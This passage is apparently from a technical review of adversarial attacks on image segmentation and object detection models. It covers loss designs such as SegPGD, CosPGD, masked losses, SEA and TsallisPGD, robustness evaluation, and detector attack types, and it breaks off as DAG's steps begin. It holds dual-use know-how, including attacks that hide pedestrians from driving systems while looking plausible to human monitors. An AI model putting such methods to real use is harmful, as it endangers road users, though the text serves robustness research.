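# Adversarial attacks on semantic image segmentation and object detection, including universal and transferable perturbations

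## What segmentation and detection models compute, and what an attacker can change

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class such as road, sky or pedestrian to every pixel of an image. An object detection model draws a box around each object and gives the box a class. Engineers use both in automated driving, video surveillance and robotics, where a program has to act on what a camera records.

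An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, computed to make a model give a wrong output. Researchers first demonstrated such perturbations on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and extended them to segmentation and detection models in spring 2017. These newer targets are harder to attack in one respect, because one perturbation has to change many outputs at once. A segmenter, for example, labels every pixel.

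### What comes out of the models

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. A segmentation network takes this grid and computes one score per class for each pixel. The class with the highest score becomes the pixel's label. For a street photograph of 1024 by 512 pixels and a set of 19 classes, the network computes about ten million scores.

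The first attacks targeted an early design called the fully convolutional network. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) describes it as an encoder followed by a decoder. The encoder, a backbone pretrained to classify images, shrinks the picture to a coarse map of features, and the decoder scales that map back up to full size. Each output label therefore depends on a wide area of the input, and the areas for neighbouring pixels overlap heavily. An attacker can change a label by altering pixels some distance away, but cannot adjust one label without disturbing those around it.

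A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with four numbers for its position and size, a class, and a confidence score. In a two-stage detector, such as the one *Faster R-CNN* (2015) introduced, one part of the network proposes regions that may hold an object, and a second part classifies each proposal and adjusts its edges. There are typically 300 proposals, according to *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016). One-stage detectors, such as SSD and most of the YOLO family, predict boxes and classes directly in a single pass. Transformer detectors such as DETR, which use the type of network behind today's language models, also predict boxes directly, but their training matches predictions to objects one to one.

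Most detectors of the first two kinds produce several overlapping boxes for the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes others of the same class that overlap it too much. Transformer detectors don't use this step (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*).

### How researchers score them

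Four public datasets recur in the literature on these attacks:

- Cityscapes contains street scenes filmed from a car in 50 cities, most of them German; Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, provide 5,000 finely labelled images and score 19 classes.
- Pascal VOC, which Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, look back on, consists of Flickr photographs with boxes for 20 classes such as car, dog and sofa, and pixel labels for a subset.
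- ADE20K has 25,000 indoor and outdoor scenes, from which Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, built a segmentation benchmark of 150 classes.
- COCO has 328,000 photographs with 2.5 million outlined objects; Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, list 91 object types, of which 80 are in common use.

The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For a class $c$,

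$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

where $TP_c$ counts the pixels of class $c$ that the model labels correctly, $FP_c$ the pixels of other classes that it wrongly labels $c$, and $FN_c$ the pixels of class $c$ that it labels as something else. Benchmarks such as Cityscapes add up these counts over the whole test set, compute an IoU for each class, and average the results.

If a model labels every pixel as road in an image with 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, its pixel accuracy is 90%. Road has 90 true positives, 10 false positives and no false negatives, so its IoU is 90%. Pedestrian has no true positives and 10 false negatives, so its IoU is 0%, and the mean IoU is 45%. A braking system using this output would have no pedestrian to brake for, which can't be seen from the pixel accuracy alone.

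The drop to 45% is so steep because the example has only two classes. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, losing every pedestrian lowers mIoU by at most one nineteenth of the scale, about 5 points, plus a little for the classes that absorb the pixels. An attack that removes one class and leaves the rest alone can therefore look mild in mIoU. Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, avoided this problem by reporting the percentage of person pixels that their attack hid and the percentage of remaining pixels whose label it preserved. IoU also favours objects that cover a large area, as Cordts and colleagues warn, so a distant pedestrian hardly counts. They add a second score that gives small objects more weight.

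Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP). For each class, an evaluator sorts all predicted boxes in the test set by confidence. Under the Pascal VOC rules, a box is correct if its intersection with a real object's box, divided by their union, exceeds 50%. Each object can match only one box, so five boxes on one car count as one correct detection and four false ones. The evaluator goes down the sorted list and tracks precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over classes.

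Suppose there are two real cars and three predicted boxes: a correct one at confidence 0.9, a false one at 0.8 and a correct one at 0.7. The average precision is 0.83, using the common convention that smooths dips in the precision-recall curve. Adding ten false boxes at confidence 0.1 leaves it at 0.83, because the detector has already found both cars at higher confidence. Adding them at confidence 0.95 instead lowers it to 0.15. An attack that adds many low-confidence false boxes may therefore barely lower mAP, even if it causes problems for software that uses the boxes.

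The overlap rule also differs between benchmarks. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for analysing detection errors, describes the COCO version, which averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. This is stricter than using 0.50 alone, so mAP scores from benchmarks with different rules are not comparable. Nguyen and colleagues note that the definitions of the terms also vary between papers.

### The perturbation, its budget and the attacker's position

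The model receives $x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change, so $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every $i$. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to move up or down by at most 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Some papers give only the number of levels, so Fischer and colleagues' $\varepsilon = 10$ means 10/255.

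This limit is a rough proxy for whether the altered image looks the same to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopt it but call for fuller measures of visual similarity. Other attacks limit the total size of the change or the number of altered pixels. An adversarial patch is a visible, printable pattern with no limit on its pixel values, but it must stay within a small area.

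*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such small changes matter, starting with a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the effects add up and the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of $n$. For a colour image of 1024 by 512 pixels and weights of similar size, the attacker's change shifts the output about 1,250 times as much as a typical random change. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common designs are close enough to linear for the same effect to occur.

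*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports a control experiment showing that the damage comes from the arrangement of a perturbation's values and hardly at all from their size. The perturbations cut one segmentation network's mIoU on Pascal VOC images from 65.5% to 4.1%. Randomly shuffling the values of each perturbation, which kept their sizes the same, returned the score to 65.5%. For a Faster R-CNN detector, mAP fell from 69.1% to 5.9% under attack, but only to 68.7% with the shuffled perturbations.

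An attacker's access to the model determines what they can compute. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, but may be able to submit images and see the model's outputs, or may compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and then use it against the target. Nguyen and colleagues add a grey-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights, which would be black-box in the two-way split. White-box results are best treated as worst-case estimates, because few outsiders have the weights of a deployed system.

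An attacker may also want any wrong output (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). For a segmentation model, the target is a full label map, such as the model's normal output with the pedestrians replaced by road or pavement. Metzen and colleagues point out that this would be less conspicuous than a scrambled map, because a person monitoring the system would see roughly the scene they expect. Against a detector, the attacker may try to make objects vanish, create phantom ones, change their classes, or produce so many boxes that NMS slows the system down.

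### The one-step attack and projected gradient descent

Training a network involves computing a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from correct, and then adjusting the weights to lower it. An attacker can run the same calculation the other way round, with the weights fixed and the image free to change. The simplest version is the one-step gradient-sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues:

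$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

- $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the attacked one.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which stay fixed.
- $y$ is the correct output: a label map for a segmenter, a set of boxes with classes for a detector.
- $L$ is the loss, which for a segmenter is an average over pixels and for a detector usually combines errors in class, in box position and in whether an object is present.
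- $\nabla_x$ gives the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value.
- $\mathrm{sign}$ keeps only the direction of that change, plus or minus.
- ε sets the size of the step, so that practically every pixel value moves by the full budget.

A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the desired output and changes the plus sign to a minus, so that the step lowers the loss for that output (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

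This method is weak because it measures the gradient only once, at the original image, and then takes a single large step. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports error rates of 63 to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 levels on classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Increasing the budget sixteenfold made little difference, presumably because the direction computed at the original image is a poor guide farther away from it.

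Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and measures the gradient afresh at each:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $k$ counts the steps, and $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of them. The step size $\alpha$ is normally smaller than ε. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ clips every pixel value to within ε of its original value, and implementations also keep it between 0 and 255. The other symbols are unchanged. Suppose a pixel value starts at 120, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. If each step raises the value, it reaches 128 after four steps. The fifth would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient changes sign along the way, later steps can move the value back, which the one-step attack cannot do.

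PGD became the standard attack largely because of experiments by Mądry and colleagues. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points within the budget around each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They tested only classifiers of small images (handwritten digits and 32-by-32-pixel photographs), so the results do not show how hard the search is for a segmenter with half a million output labels. Still, the results are a reason to distrust robustness claims based only on the one-step attack.

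### Three ways for an attack to generalise

A perturbation from either formula is specific to one image and one model, and the attacker must be able to edit the image file. Attacks become more dangerous as these restrictions are removed, and each can be removed without the others.

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that works when added to most images, including images that the attacker did not use to compute it. A perturbation transfers if it works on a model, dataset or task other than the one used to compute it. An attack generalises to the physical world if something the attacker prints or places in a scene still works after a camera records it from an uncertain distance and angle, in whatever light there is, and in the colours the printer could reproduce.

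Universality across images, transfer between networks and physical robustness do not imply one another. A universal perturbation may exploit peculiarities of one network and fail on a second, and a perturbation that transfers between networks may fail on the next photograph. Either may depend on exact pixel changes of a few intensity levels, which printing and photographing would erase. Metzen and colleagues treat universality as one precondition for a physical attack, because an attacker who places a pattern in a street cannot know which image the camera will record. They left the other preconditions to later work.

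The first attacks on segmentation and detection already divided along these lines. They appeared in three papers in March and April 2017, two of them by the same four researchers at Bosch and the University of Freiburg. In the first of these two, Fischer and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each Cityscapes image. At a budget of about 10/255, they hid over 85% of person pixels while preserving over 97% of the rest. In the second, the same team found universal perturbations for the same kind of network. Xie and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and Baidu, attacked both detectors and segmenters and found that perturbations transferred best between networks of the same architecture. Fischer and colleagues listed as an open question whether such attacks could work in the physical world.

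## How segmentation models are attacked: choosing which pixels to push

Early attacks on segmentation models ran PGD on the training loss, which is the average of the per-pixel losses. This average is a poor measure of an attack's success because it can keep rising long after the predicted labels have stopped changing.

The main attacks published since 2022 keep the PGD procedure but change how they weight each pixel. All are white-box and, except where noted, untargeted.

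### Why the average loss favours pixels that are already wrong

The loss for a single pixel is normally the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the pixel's true class. The loss is near 0 when the model is confidently right and grows without bound as $p$ approaches 0.

In an image with only two classes, a pixel whose true class has a probability of 0.9 is labeled correctly, and one whose true class has a probability of 0.01 is already labeled incorrectly. Lowering the first probability to 0.4 would change that pixel's label and add 0.8 to the total loss. Lowering the second to 0.001 would add 2.3 to the loss without changing any label.

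The gradient has the same bias. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) writes the gradient for the whole image as a sum over pixels. Each pixel's term combines how strongly its loss responds to its class scores with how strongly those scores respond to the image. The first factor acts as a weight. For cross-entropy, it is roughly proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.1 for the correct pixel and 0.99 for the wrong one, about ten times as much. With more than two classes, the exact ratio depends on how the model divides the remaining probability, but in this example the wrong pixel always gets the larger weight.

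PGD uses only the sign of the sum, so these relative weights decide whether it raises or lowers each input value. Suppose that raising one value would push the correct pixel toward misclassification and the wrong pixel back toward its correct class, changing their class scores by the same amount. An attacker should raise the value, but PGD lowers it because the wrong pixel's term is ten times as large. This makes the correct pixel harder to misclassify.

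As an attack on a segmentation network succeeds, misclassified pixels accumulate and account for more of the loss. Attacks on classifiers don't have this problem because they are finished once the single label is wrong. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tracked the loss during attacks on an adversarially trained PSPNet, a widely used segmentation network, and found that misclassified pixels dominated it. They proposed judging an attack's progress by the share of misclassified pixels rather than by the loss.

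Multiplying each weight by $p$ reverses the order. The correctly classified pixel then gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the misclassified one gets 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the pixel that still has to change has about nine times the weight. The newer attacks mostly differ in the multiplier they use.

### SegPGD: correct pixels first, then all of them

One remedy is to leave misclassified pixels out of the loss entirely, as Xie and colleagues' 2017 attack did at each step, but Gu and colleagues found that this doesn't work well. Once a pixel is left out, nothing keeps it misclassified, and later changes to the image can return it to its true label.

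Their attack, SegPGD, therefore brings the wrong pixels back gradually:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} L_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} L_i, \qquad \lambda = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

Here $L_i$ is the cross-entropy of pixel $i$, $N$ is the number of pixels, $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total number of steps. At the first step $\lambda$ is 0, so only correctly classified pixels contribute to the loss. Halfway through, a correctly classified pixel has three times the weight of a misclassified one, and by the end the two weights are almost equal. Gu and colleagues also tried two curved schedules, which worked about as well, and fixed values of $\lambda$, which worked less well.

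This schedule loses its advantage early. In the two-pixel example, with the probabilities held fixed, the wrong pixel outweighs the correct one once $\lambda$ passes 0.09, less than a fifth of the way through the run. From then on, SegPGD has a weaker form of plain PGD's bias.

### Weights that follow the model's confidence

SegPGD also treats a pixel at 0.51 and a pixel at 0.49 as opposites, although they are nearly the same. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, argue that this hard split makes the attack unstable, because a pixel that crosses the boundary suddenly changes its weight. They multiply each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the model's class probabilities and the correct answer, written as a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. This works out as

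$$w = \frac{p}{\lVert \mathbf{p} \rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ is the full list of class probabilities and $\lVert \mathbf{p} \rVert$ its length. The multiplier is 0.99 for the correct pixel in the example and 0.01 for the wrong one. If the attacker treats it as fixed within each step, the correct pixel counts about ten times as much as the wrong one.

To test the stability argument, Agnihotri and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed from one step to the next over 100 steps. The changes grew during SegPGD and stayed level during CosPGD, and CosPGD's gradient reversed direction less often. At a budget of about 8/255, plain PGD reduced the mIoU of a DeepLabV3 network on Pascal VOC to 6.8%, SegPGD to 2.7% and CosPGD to almost 0%.

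One of their example images shows where the last few points come from. PGD and SegPGD made the model label most of the image as a single class, but part of the image really was that class, so those pixels were still labeled correctly. CosPGD changed their label to a third class.

For a targeted attack, Agnihotri and colleagues replace the smooth weight with one minus the similarity to the desired output, which gives the least weight to pixels that already match the target. The smooth weight also works for tasks in which no output is simply right or wrong, such as estimating the motion between two video frames, where SegPGD's split has no direct equivalent.

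Croce and colleagues reach a similar weighting by changing the loss itself. They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's output and the correct answer. Unlike cross-entropy it has an upper limit, so no single pixel can dominate the total. Their derivation shows that its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

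$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,\log\!\left(1+\tfrac{1}{p}\right)$$

which approaches 0 as $p$ does. In the two-pixel example the correct pixel gets about 1.5 times the weight of the wrong one, a much milder preference than CosPGD's. A pixel that the model gets wrong with near certainty still drops out almost completely. This would be a serious flaw in a training loss, since training has to correct exactly those pixels, and Croce and colleagues found no benefit from training with it.

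### Masked losses, and attacks aimed at mIoU

Croce and colleagues also returned to the idea of ignoring wrong pixels. Their masked cross-entropy loss counts only the pixels that are still classified correctly, throughout the attack. They acknowledge the risk, identified by Gu and colleagues, that pixels may switch back and forth between wrong and correct. In 11 of 18 combinations of model and budget, the masked loss still gave the lowest pixel accuracy of the five single attacks they tested.

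They conjecture that the budget explains when masking works. With a large budget, the attack can push a pixel so far from its true class that it rarely returns, so the attack can safely ignore it. With a small budget, many wrong pixels stay close to the boundary, so the attack must keep giving them some weight, as the Jensen-Shannon loss does. Their results fit this explanation. On an adversarially trained VOC model, the Jensen-Shannon loss was slightly stronger at 4/255, reducing accuracy to 88.7% compared with 89.2% for the masked loss. At 12/255 the masked loss was clearly stronger, reducing accuracy to 31.5% compared with 38.6%.

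An attacker who wants to lower mIoU faces another difficulty: the score depends on the whole test set, so it can't serve directly as a loss for one image. Croce and colleagues get around this by dropping the false positives from the denominator of the IoU formula:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c \;\le\; \frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FN_c} = \frac{TP_c}{N_c}$$

The right-hand side is the share of class $c$'s pixels that the model labels correctly, where $N_c$ is the number of pixels in the class. An attack that lowers this share for every class also lowers the upper limit on mIoU. The share is a sum over correct pixels, each worth $1/N_c$, so it can be split into one term per image. The balanced masked loss therefore divides each pixel's masked loss by the number of pixels in its class, which the attacker estimates from the training set.

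If an image set had 90 road pixels for every 10 pedestrian pixels, the balanced loss would count a pedestrian pixel nine times as much as a road pixel. Of the five single attacks, the one using this loss gave the lowest mIoU in 15 of the 18 combinations. The unbalanced version usually lowered pixel accuracy more, so which attack is strongest depends partly on the metric.

### SEA: several attacks, keeping the worst case

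Different losses did best in different settings, so Croce and colleagues combined three of them into a test suite called SEA. It runs the masked, balanced masked and Jensen-Shannon attacks for 300 steps each and keeps the most damaging results.

To minimize pixel accuracy, SEA picks for each image the attack that leaves the fewest correct pixels. Minimizing mIoU requires a search, because changing the attack used on one image alters the class totals for the whole test set. SEA starts with the single attack that gives the lowest overall mIoU, then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU. It stops when a full round brings no improvement, usually after 5 to 10 rounds. The result may not be the true minimum, but the search takes almost no compute compared with the attacks.

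SEA also improves the optimiser, the procedure that updates the image. It uses APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size when progress stalls. Masked losses complicate this slightly because they can fall when a pixel becomes misclassified and leaves the sum. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when computing the gradient, and measure APGD's progress with the unmasked loss.

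In experiments, attacks sometimes got stuck at the intended budget, whichever loss they used, although larger budgets eventually brought accuracy to zero. One solution is to start with a larger budget than intended and shrink it. For a final budget of 12/255, an attack of 300 steps spends 90 steps at 24/255, 90 at 18/255 and the last 120 at 12/255, clipping the perturbation to the smaller limit each time. With the same number of steps, this nearly always did better than one long run or three shorter runs from random starting points.

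At 12/255, SEA cut the adversarially trained VOC model's pixel accuracy from 92.7% to 28.1% and left an mIoU of 5.5%. SegPGD left 45.3% accuracy and 15.8% mIoU. SEA uses three times as many steps in total, but the masked loss alone lowered accuracy to 31.5% with the same 300 steps as SegPGD. Extending each of SEA's runs to 500 steps lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points at 8/255 and 12/255.

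Croce and colleagues also compared their attacks with ALMA prox, which looks for the smallest perturbation that makes 99% of an image's pixels wrong. They used 160 VOC images and an adversarially trained model. At a perturbation size of 32/255, ALMA prox still failed on 77% of the images after 500 steps, while the masked loss failed on none after 300.

### TsallisPGD: changing the weights during the attack

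The attacks so far each have a fixed idea of which confidence levels matter, apart from SegPGD's gradual return to equal weights. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, make this preference adjustable. They replace cross-entropy with a family of losses that has one parameter, $q$:

$$L_q = \frac{1-p^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For any other value, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^{1-q}$. With $q = 0$ the multiplier is $p$, which gives the nine-to-one reversal in the two-pixel example. Negative values of $q$ favour confident, correct pixels even more.

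Combining the multiplier with cross-entropy's own weight gives approximately $p^{1-q}(1-p)$. This is small at both ends, for pixels that are already lost and for pixels about which the model is almost certain. It is largest at

$$p^{*} = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

so the attacker can choose where the push is strongest. The peak is at 0.75 for $q=-2$, at 0.5 for $q=0$ and at 0 for $q=1$. The formula is exact for two classes. With more classes it gives the peak of a lower bound on the gradient, which Matyasko and colleagues use as a stand-in.

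They first tested six fixed values of $q$ on three adversarially trained models. On the VOC model at 12/255, accuracy was 52.4% with cross-entropy and 31.5% with $q=-1$. But no value was best everywhere. On the same model, $q=0$ did better at 8/255 and $q=0.5$ did better at 4/255. Taking the worst case over several values beat any one value alone, which suggests that different values succeed on different images.

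TsallisPGD is meant to get some of that benefit in one run by changing $q$ steadily from −2 to 1. Matyasko and colleagues chose these endpoints from six candidates using validation images, then kept them for every model and budget. Like SegPGD, the attack starts by focusing on pixels that are still correctly classified and ends with plain cross-entropy, but it focuses on the correct pixels for much longer. In the earlier example, with the probabilities held fixed, the misclassified pixel regains the larger weight only about five sixths of the way through the run.

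An attack can also start with pixels the model labels less confidently. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) begin with pixels that the model labels correctly but with confidence below 0.8, since these are the easiest to change. They expect the errors to spread because a segmentation model uses surrounding pixels to decide each label. Their attack, EroSeg, then raises the threshold to include pixels with higher confidence. It brought mIoU on VOC below 3% by the tenth step.

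The two approaches may differ less than they appear to. EroSeg's formula puts the threshold at about 0.91 after one step and above 0.99 after five, so for most of the run it excludes only pixels the model is nearly certain about. Song and colleagues compared EroSeg with PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and one other attack, but not with the masked loss or TsallisPGD, so it is still unclear which pixels an attacker should push first.

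### The attacks compared at 300 steps

Matyasko and colleagues ran six attacks on seven models at three budgets each. Every attack used 300 steps, the APGD optimiser and the shrinking budget, so the differences between the attacks come from the loss. The table gives the percentage of pixels still labelled correctly in some of these tests. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Model and budget | No attack | Plain PGD | SegPGD | CosPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked | TsallisPGD |
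|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, ordinary PSPNet, 0.25/255 | 95.3 | 22.1 | 14.1 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Cityscapes, ordinary PSPNet, 1/255 | 95.3 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VOC, adversarially trained UPerNet, 4/255 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| VOC, adversarially trained UPerNet, 8/255 | 92.7 | 77.2 | 73.0 | 73.1 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| VOC, adversarially trained UPerNet, 12/255 | 92.7 | 53.1 | 35.9 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
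| Average rank for accuracy, all 21 tests | | 5.95 | 4.05 | 2.81 | 3.71 | 2.43 | 1.38 |

TsallisPGD had the best average rank and gave the lowest or tied-lowest accuracy in 16 of the 21 tests, but its lead over the next-best loss was usually small. On the VOC model at 12/255, replacing plain cross-entropy with the masked loss lowered accuracy by 21.6 points, and switching from the masked loss to TsallisPGD lowered it by another 0.8 points.

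How much the loss matters depends on the model and the budget. The VOC model was trained with PIR-AT, a form of adversarial training, at a budget of 4/255. Under attack at that budget, it misclassifies only about a tenth of its pixels. This leaves few wrong pixels to distort the gradient, and all six attacks end within half a point of one another. At three times the training budget, the strongest and weakest attacks are more than 22 points apart.

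For the ordinary Cityscapes model, the differences are large only at 0.25/255. Saving the image with whole-number pixel values erases a change of a quarter of a level, so this row shows the model's sensitivity more than a usable attack. At 1/255, the smallest change that survives saving, even plain PGD leaves only 3.9% of pixels correct, so an attacker with full access to an ordinary model hardly needs the newer losses. They are mainly useful for testing models claimed to be robust.

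The comparison leaves out SEA and the balanced masked loss. Croce and colleagues tested both on what appears to be the same VOC model, and their figure for the masked loss at 12/255 is also 31.5%, which allows a partial comparison. SEA reaches 28.1%, lower than TsallisPGD's 30.7%, but takes three times as much computation. For mIoU, the balanced masked loss reached 6.7% in a single run of 300 steps, against 9.7% for TsallisPGD. Weighting by class size seems to matter more for mIoU than fine adjustments to the confidence weights.

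The optimiser matters about as much as the loss. In Croce and colleagues' tests, CosPGD reduced this model's accuracy to 56.6% at 12/255 and was weaker than SegPGD on every model. In Matyasko and colleagues' 2026 tests, it reduced accuracy to 34.6% and ranked above SegPGD. Croce and colleagues ran CosPGD with ordinary PGD steps at a constant budget, while Matyasko and colleagues gave it the same optimiser as the other attacks. The implementation may also have contributed to the difference, since Croce and colleagues wrote their own version and describe a different way of turning class scores into the values that the similarity compares.

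### How weak attacks made segmentation models look sturdy

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017), the first broad evaluation of segmentation models under attack, predates all of these improvements. It covered eight architectures on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. The most robust was a version of Deeplab v2 that processes each image at three sizes and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, it kept 53% of its normal IoU under a one-step attack and 21.5% under an iterative one. Arnab and colleagues recommended such networks for safety-critical uses because of their "inherent robustness".

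According to Matyasko and colleagues, early studies of this kind created the mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. Arnab and colleagues concluded only that some segmentation networks withstand attacks better than others.

The attacks behind these figures were weak by later standards. At 8/255, the iterative attack took ten steps of one intensity level each, so a pixel value had to move in the same direction in eight of them to reach the perturbation limit. The main iterative attack pushed each pixel's prediction towards the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability, and it kept pushing pixels that were already misclassified.

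Scoring also makes a segmentation model look robust when the attack is only unfinished. A classifier fails completely when its one label changes, but a segmentation model's score still counts every pixel the attack hasn't yet caused it to mislabel.

Arnab and colleagues found that a conditional random field, a component that encourages nearby and similar-looking pixels to take the same label, can make a network look more robust than it is. Networks with this component seemed to resist untargeted attacks much better because they were more confident, and the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes at very high confidence. One such network averaged 99.1% confidence, compared with 95.2% for the same design without the component. Perturbations computed on the network without the component worked better against the full network than those computed on the full network itself. Under targeted attacks,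 the component's advantage disappeared.

Other early results suggested that segmentation models were robust. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, found that perturbations computed on one segmentation model barely affected another. They could also detect attacked images almost perfectly by segmenting two overlapping crops and checking whether the labels agreed in the overlap. Both findings applied only to the two attacks they tested.

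The correction began with longer attacks. Gu and colleagues took a PSPNet trained with DDCAT, an adversarial training method that had been tested with few attack steps. At 8/255 on VOC, its mIoU was 28.5% after 10 steps of plain PGD, 19.0% after 20, 14.3% after 40 and 10.5% after 100. Another adversarially trained PSPNet, on Cityscapes, fell from 28.8% after 10 steps to 4.0% after 100. An ordinary PSPNet on VOC was already down to 5.2% after 10 steps, so the short tests had mainly overstated the robustness of adversarially trained models.

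Attacks with better losses removed most of the remaining accuracy. Croce and colleagues used SEA to attack a DDCAT-trained PSPNet on VOC and reduced its pixel accuracy to 0.2% at 2/255, a quarter of the budget that Gu and colleagues had used, and to 0.0% at 8/255.

SEA could still overestimate the robustness of some defences. All three of its attacks follow gradients, and a model whose gradients give no useful direction can still be vulnerable to other methods. The standard test suite for classifiers includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, partly to catch such cases. Croce and colleagues left designing an equivalent for segmentation to future work, and consider their suite reliable mainly for adversarially trained models, which rarely have this problem.

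## How object detectors are attacked: proposals, confidence scores and duplicate removal

A segmentation model outputs one label per pixel, so an attack on it has a fixed set of outputs to change. A two-stage detector instead classifies boxes that it proposes from the image, so a perturbation that makes it misclassify one set of boxes may also make it propose a different set. The earliest attacks on detectors had to work around this problem. Later attacks targeted other parts of the pipeline as detector designs changed.

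### What an attacker can reach at each stage

In a two-stage detector, the region proposal network proposes many candidate boxes and gives each an objectness score, the estimated chance that the box holds any object. R-AP, one of the attacks in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks this first stage. It lowers the objectness scores and distorts the edges of the boxes, which leaves the second stage with poor proposals.

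The second stage scores each proposal for every class, including "background". Raising a wrong class's score above the right one's changes the label, and raising the background score makes the detector miss the object. Of the 23 attacks in the survey, 20 act on class scores. An attacker can also shift or shrink a box until it overlaps too little with the real object for the detection to count, even if the class is right.

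Non-maximum suppression (NMS), the last stage, has no learned weights. It removes duplicate boxes based on their confidence and overlap, and an attacker can influence both through the earlier stages. Small, scattered boxes with high confidence overlap too little for NMS to remove them.

These components allow four kinds of outcome. *TOG* and its follow-up, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), define three of them, and latency attacks add the fourth:

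- Vanishing: the attacker lowers objectness or class scores, or raises the background score.
- Fabrication: the attacker raises the scores of empty candidates.
- Mislabelling: the attacker changes the classes but leaves the boxes in place.
- Slowdown: the attacker adds so many candidates that NMS, or the software after it, takes too long. The real objects may still be in the output.

### Dense Adversary Generation

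Xie and colleagues treat segmentation and detection as the same problem. Both tasks classify many targets in one image (pixels in segmentation, proposals in detection). Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), assigns a wrong label to every target and changes the image until no target keeps its correct label.

The wrong labels come from a random reshuffling of the classes, drawn separately for each image. If it maps dog to train, every dog target in that image gets the label train. (In their experiments, Xie and colleagues left background targets alone.) The attack then lowers this loss:

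$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[f_{l_n}(X,t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X,t_n)\Big]$$

Here $X$ is the image, $t_n$ is the $n$-th of $N$ targets, $l_n$ is its correct class and $l'_n$ is the assigned wrong one. The function $f$ gives the model's raw score for a class, before the model converts scores into probabilities. A proposal that scores 9 for dog and 2 for train adds 7 to the loss. Because the loss uses raw scores, it doesn't give more weight to targets that the model already gets wrong, whereas cross-entropy does.

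Each step of DAG works as follows:

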